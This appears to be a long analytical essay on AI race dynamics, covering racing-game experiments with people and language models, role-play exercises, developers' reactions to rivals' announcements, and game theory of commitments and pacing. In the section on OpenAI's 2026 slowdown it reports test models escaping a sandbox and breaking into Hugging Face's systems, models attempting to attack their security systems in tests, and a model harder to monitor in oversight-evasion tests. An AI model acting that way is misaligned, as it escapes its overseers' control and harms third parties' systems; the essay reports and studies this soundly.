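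The experiment couldn't have shown that being hopelessly behind deters people, because a player who is certain to lose should always choose Unsafe. That choice earns an extra 1.4 units per round, and losers never suffer a setback. A player who is certain to win should avoid Unsafe because, with nine rounds and a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe move adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units, an expected loss of about 7 units.

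In a patent race, by contrast, a firm that gives up saves the cost of its research. An AI developer that fell far behind could drop out and save billions on chips, or it might stay in and cut its safety tests, thinking it had little to lose. The experiment resembles only the second situation. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, also found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

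### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often five of the models and the human participants chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last two columns show how much the rival's last move and the gap between the players contributed to a statistical model's predictions of the next choice. The maximum risk, the round number and the player's own last move account for the rest.

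| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely helped predict its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people, yet the rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it predicted theirs. A player's average rate of unsafe play is therefore a very poor guide to how it responds to news.

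Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, came closest to following a simple cutoff. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The choices people made in the original experiment varied much more.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. This could mean that falling behind led it to take more risks, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker. It then chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. These figures don't show that leading makes a model reckless, because models that choose Unsafe more often also get ahead more often, as is true of people.

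The description of the executive had a far larger effect than any news about the race. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring one increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, attitude to risk, as measured by a gambling task before the race, had almost no relation to unsafe play.

It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested only an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. The seven models might have done better on that test, but these simulations are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

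### Role-playing exercises

People who play as teams and negotiate with each other might behave more like companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 of the 43 included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

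Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, teams choose policies and AI research without knowing the others' choices for that turn. They can also keep their actions and research secret. The game leads up to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. Secrecy didn't prevent racing, because teams used hacking and spies to find out what their rivals were doing. In quite a few games, a team or alliance that learned it was losing attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In the patent-race models and the two-player experiment, a follower can't attack and can only speed up, slow down or give up.

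In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements.

These results fit the view that news encourages racing, but the design of the game accounts for some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies would race unless governments acted. The teams had goals to achieve before the game ended, and nobody had to live with a disaster afterwards. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions, and supplied the recollections that the findings are based on. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

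The games also included no controlled comparison between open and secret research. Testing whether publicity causes racing would require otherwise identical games in which some groups could see each other's research and others couldn't. The fact that nobody delayed for safety is harder to dismiss, since many participants knew about the dangers and were directly invited to wait.

### How far the results apply to companies

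Participants in the two-player experiment received only £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. One player's setback also did no harm to the other, so participants may have been less willing to slow down together than companies that feared a common disaster would be.

The participants were 28 years old on average and came from about 46 countries, so they weren't a class of students, but they also weren't executives. Each decided alone within two minutes, while a company has time to consult its staff, directors and lawyers. Consultation might make a company less likely to copy a rival's last move out of irritation, but it might also give people inside the company more chances to argue that it mustn't fall behind.

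Players saw each other's exact progress and moves after every round, whereas developers rarely see how careful a rival has been. In the experiment, a rival's conduct influenced players more consistently than its progress did, so they might have behaved very differently without that information. If Szkup and Trevino's findings carry over, people with only vague information will underestimate others' willingness to cooperate, and will race more than they would with clear information.

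Both players also always had the same information and knew that they did, so the experiment can't test the publicity multiplier by comparing a leak with a public announcement.

Players also didn't decide what to disclose. In Kocourek's model, a firm reveals a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already revealed one, and does so immediately only if research is so difficult that the rival is unlikely to catch up soon. If research is easy, firms stay silent. If it is moderately difficult, each would like to reveal its breakthrough but prefers to wait for the other to go first. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can also discourage disclosure. AI developers announce results constantly, even though this reasoning implies that those expecting rivals to catch up within months should say little. Presumably they also want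 to impress customers and investors, whom these models leave out.

Data on real firms show that companies sometimes disclose more research where they are behind. In 2011 the United States changed its patent law to favour the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent, which put firms that were slow to file at a disadvantage. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, found that firms responded by publishing more scientific papers in the technologies where they lagged. Earlier work that Kocourek reviews suggests a motive, since publishing a result can prevent or delay a rival's patent on it. AI developers may have different reasons to publicise their work, but a developer that takes every announcement as proof of a rival's lead could end up trying to catch up with a company that is behind it.

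## What developers did after rivals' announcements, rumours and warnings

Outside laboratory experiments, the evidence of how developers react to each other comes from launch dates, leaked memos and what executives say afterwards. It's easy to read too much into this evidence, because companies announce things so often that almost every launch comes soon after a rival's.

### What would count as evidence of tipping

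Tipping is a change from restraint to racing, so a quick product launch isn't enough to show it. An outsider would need evidence that the developer did something soon after hearing the news, and that something besides the timing connects the two. The developer should also have departed from an earlier schedule and compromised safety, for example by shortening testing, weakening safeguards or moving safety staff to other work.

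Timing alone is weak evidence that a developer launched something in response to a rival. If a developer has three rivals, and each announces something notable at random times, once every two months on average, then by chance about half of the developer's launches will come within two weeks after a rival's announcement.

Frontier models take months to build. A model that comes out three weeks after a rival's was nearly finished when the rival's appeared, so the news can have affected only the launch date and the last stages of testing. Comparing what the developer did with what it had planned the day before the news helps show the effect, but outsiders usually learn those plans only from leaks. Executives' denials are weak evidence by themselves, since no company likes to look rattled, and so are headlines that call every launch a response to the last one.

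Even a case that met all three criteria might not be an example of tipping. The news might have made the developer value a lead more highly without changing what it expected of its rivals. And a developer that was already racing can't be tipped into a race.

### Google's code red and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Goldman (2025) recalled that Google soon declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. According to Datamation's *OpenAI Declares Code Red as Google's Gemini 3 Threatens ChatGPT*, Google moved teams from its research division and other departments to AI development, which led to the launch of its chatbot Bard in early 2023.

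Google could move quickly because it already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it hadn't released widely. For that reason, this case looks the most like a departure from restraint. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and had set up a fast track for ethical reviews of new products. If that report is right, Google met all three criteria. But Google mainly learned from ChatGPT's success how much people wanted a chatbot and how much its search business had to lose. In the global-games model, this looks more like a rise in θ, the trust a developer needs before it will hold back, than a fall in Google's trust in OpenAI.

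DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which looks like an open admission that it was changing its schedule. OpenAI released a small reasoning model called o3-mini four days after the post, but that matched the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, before R1 came out, when he said o3-mini would arrive in a couple of weeks. OpenAI may have moved other releases, but Altman didn't say which. Meta also responded, reportedly by setting up war rooms to study R1, but studying a rival's published model needn't make a developer less careful.

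### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on AI agents and advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and 10 days after the memo.

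The memo is good evidence that OpenAI responded, but accounts differ on whether it changed the launch date. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to the 9th because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reported her saying that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, which suggests it was finished before the memo.

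Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.2 early even though it clearly didn't build the model in response to Gemini 3. If the original date was in December, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days.

The evidence that safety suffered is weaker still. According to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later launch to allow more time to improve the model, which doesn't necessarily mean more time to test its safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

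The code red may not have been a decision to race. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora 2 to concentrate on ChatGPT. A company that does this is competing for customers, possibly at the expense of its most ambitious research. OpenAI had also declared code reds before, whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one thing, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). This one was meant to be short. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

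Parallel work can easily look like imitation. Google's researchers said that Gemini 3 owed part of its success to better pretraining, the first stage of building a model. This surprised people who thought developers had exhausted that approach. Three weeks later, OpenAI said that it had also improved pretraining for GPT-5.2. Kahn mentions speculation that Google's progress had caught OpenAI off guard, but OpenAI could hardly have copied the idea in that time.

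### Claude Mythos Preview and access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, to use its hacking abilities to secure their software. A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests from people doing legitimate security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reported that the model could analyse compiled software for weaknesses, and that OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified professionals.

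SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described the launch as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, agreed but pointed out that the access programme had existed since February. OpenAI explained that it expected to have much more capable models within months and wanted defenders to be ready. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) said "Anthropic envy" may have played some part, but saw both companies moving towards a more secure way of releasing dangerous models.

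No memo or leaked schedule shows whether OpenAI was responding to Mythos. In a week it could have brought forward an announcement, and perhaps fine-tuned a model, but it could not have designed the programme, which was already two months old. Even if OpenAI was responding, it was copying a precaution. Pursuit in Ding's sense would mean bringing research forward, and nobody has shown that OpenAI did that.

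### OpenAI slows down, and Anthropic doesn't follow

OpenAI's actions in summer 2026 are evidence against the idea that a developer will hold back only if its rivals do. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, which by its definition could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

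OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. OpenAI now also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all tests in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that the monitored training and tests needed about 20% more computing power as a result.

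Anthropic doesn't seem to have treated these announcements as either an invitation to slow down too or a chance to get ahead of a company that had just revealed a very strong model. On 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A report that long was probably in preparation before OpenAI's first announcement. The leading companies had all endorsed "pacing" by then, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

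The monitoring lag may be part of the explanation. OpenAI described its two-week training pause only after it had ended, so nobody could have joined it. Even OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Short pauses can't easily prompt others to pause when news takes this long to arrive.

OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its rivals. It had suffered an embarrassing security failure, and its own safety framework required better safeguards before work on Astra could continue. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. The pause shows that a developer can accept some competitive disadvantage, at least for a few weeks, when the evidence of danger comes from its own models. Because OpenAI had these other reasons, the pause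 doesn't show how a developer's trust in its rivals affects what it does.

The delay seems to have helped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the security systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time when OpenAI switched off its safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own models that week. OpenAI said that it had met its safety conditions, and no leak has contradicted this, although the dates alone might suggest that competition cut the slowdown short. OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder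 to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the problem serious.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The best-documented response to news of a rival involved the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether the equations can break down, with a smoothly moving fluid reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can.

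According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. "Inspired by these rumors", and by a leap in the performance of a model it was training, OpenAI set that model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

The rumours turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had solved a version of a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, rather than two Millennium problems. This was a major result and a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster has described the work as a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project.

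The dates below come from OpenAI's two September posts, Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents both sides' accounts together.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster have their breakthrough |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its paused training run and begins training a new internal model |
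| 1 September | OpenAI's researchers hear the rumours and start their effort |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents complete the proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and contacts the two mathematicians |
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster publish their result on the Euler equations |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

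Counting back 88 hours from 5 September gives a start no later than the morning of 2 September, so OpenAI had agents working on the problems within about a day of hearing the rumours.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave each group a different version of a problem, so that some tried to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. In all, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent each other 2.7 million messages.

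The rumours probably determined when OpenAI made its attempt and how much computing power it committed, but with a new model exceptionally good at mathematics, it would probably have tried famous problems anyway. OpenAI named the rumours as a cause, which companies seldom do, and began the effort almost immediately after they arrived. But it also cited the progress of its model, which had then been in training for four days. The model may well have come from the training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, since the dates match, but the company hasn't said so.

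Buckmaster's account of what OpenAI was already doing differs from the company's. According to Scientific American, he said that OpenAI seemed to have a team on the problem before it heard about the pair's work, and alleged that it then switched its attention to "forcing", an often-ignored approach in which an outside force acts on the fluid. In his account the news redirected an existing project, while in OpenAI's it helped to start the project, and the agents' success with Euler determined the direction. In both accounts, OpenAI changed what it was doing within days of hearing about a rival.

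They also disagree about whether OpenAI learned only that a problem was solvable or also how to solve it. Howlett reports that OpenAI's proof uses a method similar to the pair's, but that Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, emphatically denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication.

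The pair had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in their research. OpenAI says it didn't look at any particular user's data to solve the problem, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Developers whose staff use each other's products could also leak news through them.

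None of this is evidence of weaker safety. OpenAI says it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests of frontier models. This is the company's own account, but its August rules already required monitoring whenever a model this capable used tools in a test, so skipping it would have broken a promise made barely two weeks earlier. OpenAI redirected a model it already had, and as far as anyone knows, the effort didn't bring forward the release of any model.

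The stakes also differed from those of a race to build more powerful AI. Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first, but a hurried proof doesn't endanger anyone else, so a developer that rushes to prove a theorem might still refuse to rush a safety test.

The case does show how quickly a developer can react. OpenAI needed about a day once it had heard, because it had a suitable model and enough computing power to run it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the time it takes to find out delays a rival's reaction. A developer in OpenAI's position could answer a rumour long before anyone had checked whether it was true.

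This rumour was false, or at least badly exaggerated. Alpöge and Buckmaster had kept quiet while they rewrote a barely readable computer-generated proof so that other mathematicians could follow it. Their silence allowed a story about two Millennium problems to spread, much as Soviet secrecy allowed American fears of a missile gap to grow. Announcing early what they had really done might have provoked OpenAI less than the rumour did, but it might also have pointed OpenAI towards a promising approach, so it's hard to say that openness would have served them better.

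Buckmaster and Alpöge also rushed. They learned of OpenAI's proof on 6 September and published their own result the next day, in what Willison calls a "hastily published version". News of a rival changed their schedule and lowered the quality of their work, although it affected readability rather than safety.

### Shortened tests, and news that drew no response

There is evidence that developers have shortened their safety tests, but it doesn't link the changes to particular announcements. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper attributed this to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The report came less than three months after R1's release, but a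 company under pressure from several rivals might cut its testing without reacting to any one of them.

Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in February 2026 and gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In its revised policy, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer in a coordination game would argue this if it expected others to race, but a developer that simply wanted to keep going could argue it just as easily. The argument also relied on a general expectation about other companies, and Axios doesn't connect it to any particular piece of news.

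Steady pressure of this kind may matter more than any single disclosure. If so, a search for sudden reactions will miss much of competition's effect, because a developer can cut its testing by a week with each release without ever making a dramatic decision to stop being careful.

Some disclosures seem to have had no effect on rivals. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic warned about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development. No leading developer is known to have paused in response. OpenAI did pause a month later, but that followed its own security failure.

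The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was an even more striking display of capability than the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge found it while working with Anthropic's model Claude. His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). OpenAI's announcement may therefore have given someone at a rival company new mathematics to build on, which is different from making him hurry.

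No developer has publicly changed its plans because of the Riemann proof, but only a few weeks have passed, so this is weak evidence that none has changed them privately. Outsiders know what OpenAI did on 1 September largely because OpenAI chose to describe it when faced with a dispute over credit. If the effort had failed, outsiders might never have heard of it.

The table compares the main cases against the three criteria. "None shown" means that nobody has produced good evidence of an effect, though there may still have been one.

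| News | Dated response | Departure from an earlier schedule | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google declared a code red within weeks | Yes; Google moved teams onto AI and launched Bard | Reported: faster reviews and more tolerance of risk |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Altman promised earlier releases after 7 days | Promised, but o3-mini came out when planned | None shown |
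| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Altman declared a code red after 13 days | Reported: GPT-5.2 came out up to 20 days early; OpenAI denied that the code red set the date | None shown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI expanded its access programme after 7 days | None shown; the programme began in February | None shown |
| OpenAI's slowdown, August 2026 | Unclear; Anthropic said after 7 days that it needn't pause | None shown | None shown |
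| Navier–Stokes rumours, September 2026 | OpenAI started work within about a day | No earlier schedule known; OpenAI redirected an existing model | None shown; OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards |

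## Can commitments move developers from racing to restraint?

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without asking its rivals for anything in return, and none of them is known to have followed. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down too must convince them that it will keep restraining itself if they do. Economists who study arms races have worked out when words alone can achieve this, and political scientists have studied what to add when words aren't enough.

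### When talk is enough

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. With racing in place of arming, one developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival races | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Restrain** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the developer's loss from racing, for instance from added danger, *m* is its gain from leading alone, and *d* is its loss from being left behind. Each developer knows its own *c* but not its rival's. Developers are therefore unsure about each other's character, rather than about a shared technology as in a global game. The trust that restraint requires, called θ in earlier sections, is (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *m*).

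Suppose *d* is 1.2, *m* is 0.05, and *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Racing is dominant for the 5% of developers whose *c* is below 0.05, and the other 95% would prefer mutual restraint. But a developer with a *c* of 0.1 needs to be 95.7% sure that its rival will show restraint and can't be more than 95% sure, so it races, as does every developer with a *c* below about 0.11. This raises the chance of meeting a racer to 11%, which leads developers with a *c* of up to 0.17 to race, and after nine rounds of this reasoning every developer races.

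Making aggressive developers rarer doesn't help. *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification* (Li and Wang, 2013) restates the condition for this spiral: for every possible *c*, the share of developers with costs below *c*, multiplied by *d*, must be at least *c*. In the example, that only requires *d* to be at least 1. If *d* were 0.8, one developer in five would restrain itself whatever its rival did, and the spiral would stop with only 20% racing.

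The two developers might exchange messages before they choose. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the messages take no effort to send and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which such talk can lead to restraint, even though promises of restraint might seem impossible to believe when every developer, including one that plans to race, wants its rival to hold back. Their paper *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) explains the result more simply.

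Each developer says either "Dove" or "Hawk". Those with the highest racing costs say Dove and mean it. Those with the lowest costs also say Dove, to deceive their rivals. Developers in between say Hawk, because they care most about matching the rival's action, and saying Hawk ensures that they will know what it will be once both have spoken. If both say Hawk, both restrain, since each has shown that racing isn't its dominant strategy. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both race. If both say Dove, the sincere ones restrain and the deceivers race. Sincere developers can accept the risk of being deceived because the nervous ones in the middle, who would otherwise have kept the spiral going, have identified themselves by saying Hawk.

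The table applies their equations to the example, changing only *m*.

| Share for which racing is dominant | Mutual restraint without talk | Mutual restraint with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 43% |
| 1% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 85% |

At 5%, there is also a 27% chance that one developer races against a rival that trusted it. Above about 8%, this kind of equilibrium no longer exists. Talk is never guaranteed to work, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

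Talk has a mixed record in real arms races. Baliga and Sjöström note that Britain proposed a pause in battleship building before the First World War and Germany refused. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he didn't intend to respect. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

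### When one developer goes first

A developer can also show restraint instead of announcing it. Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, add a leader to a global game in which players decide whether to invest in a new technology. The leader chooses first, publicly and irreversibly, and two or more followers then choose simultaneously. If we replace investing with restraint, a developer's gain from restraint is the share of other developers that show restraint, minus θ. The leader knows θ, while each follower has only a noisy private estimate of it.

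If θ were 2/3 and everyone chose at once, precise private signals would lead them all to race. If a leader chooses first, only one equilibrium has developers using simple cutoffs: the leader restrains whenever θ is below 1, and all the followers do the same. Followers that see the leader restrain learn that θ is below 1, and each knows that the others have learned it too. They can also infer that the leader expected them to follow, since it would have lost by restraining alone. Kyriazis and Lou can rule out every other pattern of behaviour only if the followers' own estimates are noisy enough.

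The result depends on the leader's choice being irreversible. A developer that pauses a training run can restart it the next day, so its rivals learn much less from the pause. In the model, the leader and followers also have the same interests, but a real rival might see the pause as a chance to overtake.

Kyriazis and Lou contrast their model with one by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in which interests do conflict. There, a policymaker that knows its own strength acts before the other players decide. A central bank, for example, might raise interest rates to deter speculators from attacking its currency. A very strong bank wouldn't need to do this, and a very weak one would be defeated anyway, so the rise suggests that a large enough attack could defeat the bank. Several outcomes are then possible, depending on what speculators expect of each other. A developer that announces a pause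 may similarly reveal that its security is poor or that its next model is alarmingly good, and either could encourage a rival to speed up.

### What makes a promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They sort costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on later conduct. The last column gives illustrative examples for AI developers.

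| Signal | When the cost falls | Does keeping the promise avoid the cost? | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Sales lost by delaying a model |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The yearly expense of hosting outside inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the developer gets it back | A deposit that it forfeits if it races |

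The two payoff tables in the background section show why the third column matters. A sincere developer, with the payoffs of the first table, gains 2 by persuading its rival that it will show restraint, because both then show restraint instead of racing. A developer with the payoffs of the second table intends to race, and the same persuasion raises its payoff by 3, from 2 to 5. This deceiver would accept a higher cost than the sincere developer to be believed, so neither a sunk cost nor an instalment cost can separate them.

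A deposit of 1.5 that a developer forfeits by racing works better. The would-be deceiver then gets 3.5 from racing against a restrained rival, less than the 4 it gets by restraining. The sincere developer gets its full deposit back.

However, the deposit has to exceed what the developer could gain by cheating. If a lone lead became worth 50 instead of 5, the deposit would have to be more than 46. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to whoever gains a decisive advantage from AI. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a developer's intentions change. A company that made a sincere promise may break it after replacing its chief executive or acquiring new shareholders.

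Reputation is the usual way to make a commitment credible, but it works only if somebody punishes a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Customers might likewise forgive a developer that broke a promise to its rivals and thereby produced a better model. Employees may be less forgiving, since AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

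### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can reduce its risk by promising restraint on the condition that its rivals restrain too. Suppose A is bound to restrain if B does, and to race if B races. In both of the background section's tables, B then gets 4 by restraining and 2 by racing. A binding conditional promise therefore solves even the prisoner's dilemma, and B doesn't have to trust A's intentions.

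In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise is worth little unless something binds A to it. In a coordination game, A would want to keep the promise, but if two developers have each promised to follow the other, each may wait for the other to start.

A Lawfare article on antitrust law quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Hassabis gave a similar answer at Davos, but without the verification condition. The company's statement is only an expectation, and it can't take effect until someone can verify a rival's pause.

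Safety frameworks also contain conditions that can weaken restraint. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, described in the previous section, less careful rivals are also a reason not to pause.

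Such clauses protect a careful developer from being the only one disadvantaged by safety measures. But they also make safeguards strategic complements by design. If several developers had such clauses, one careless release could entitle all of them to relax their safeguards, and everyone would learn from the required public acknowledgements that this had begun.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together, rather than race, when dangerous capabilities are discovered. It describes four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they share a single auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The shared auditor would solve much of the verification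 problem, and the law would add a penalty that applies even to developers who don't respond to public pressure.

### The first pacing essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that companies have done so, not as halting training or technical progress.

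The first of Amodei's three steps is for each leading developer to host embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said the second would require coordination across the industry and the third would require global coordination.

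This order fits the theory. Embedded evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but they could make later promises checkable. Hosting them is also an example of a leader going first, although Anthropic could still ask them to leave.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all agreed with the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Altman had already been moving in this direction. In July, Axios quoted him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

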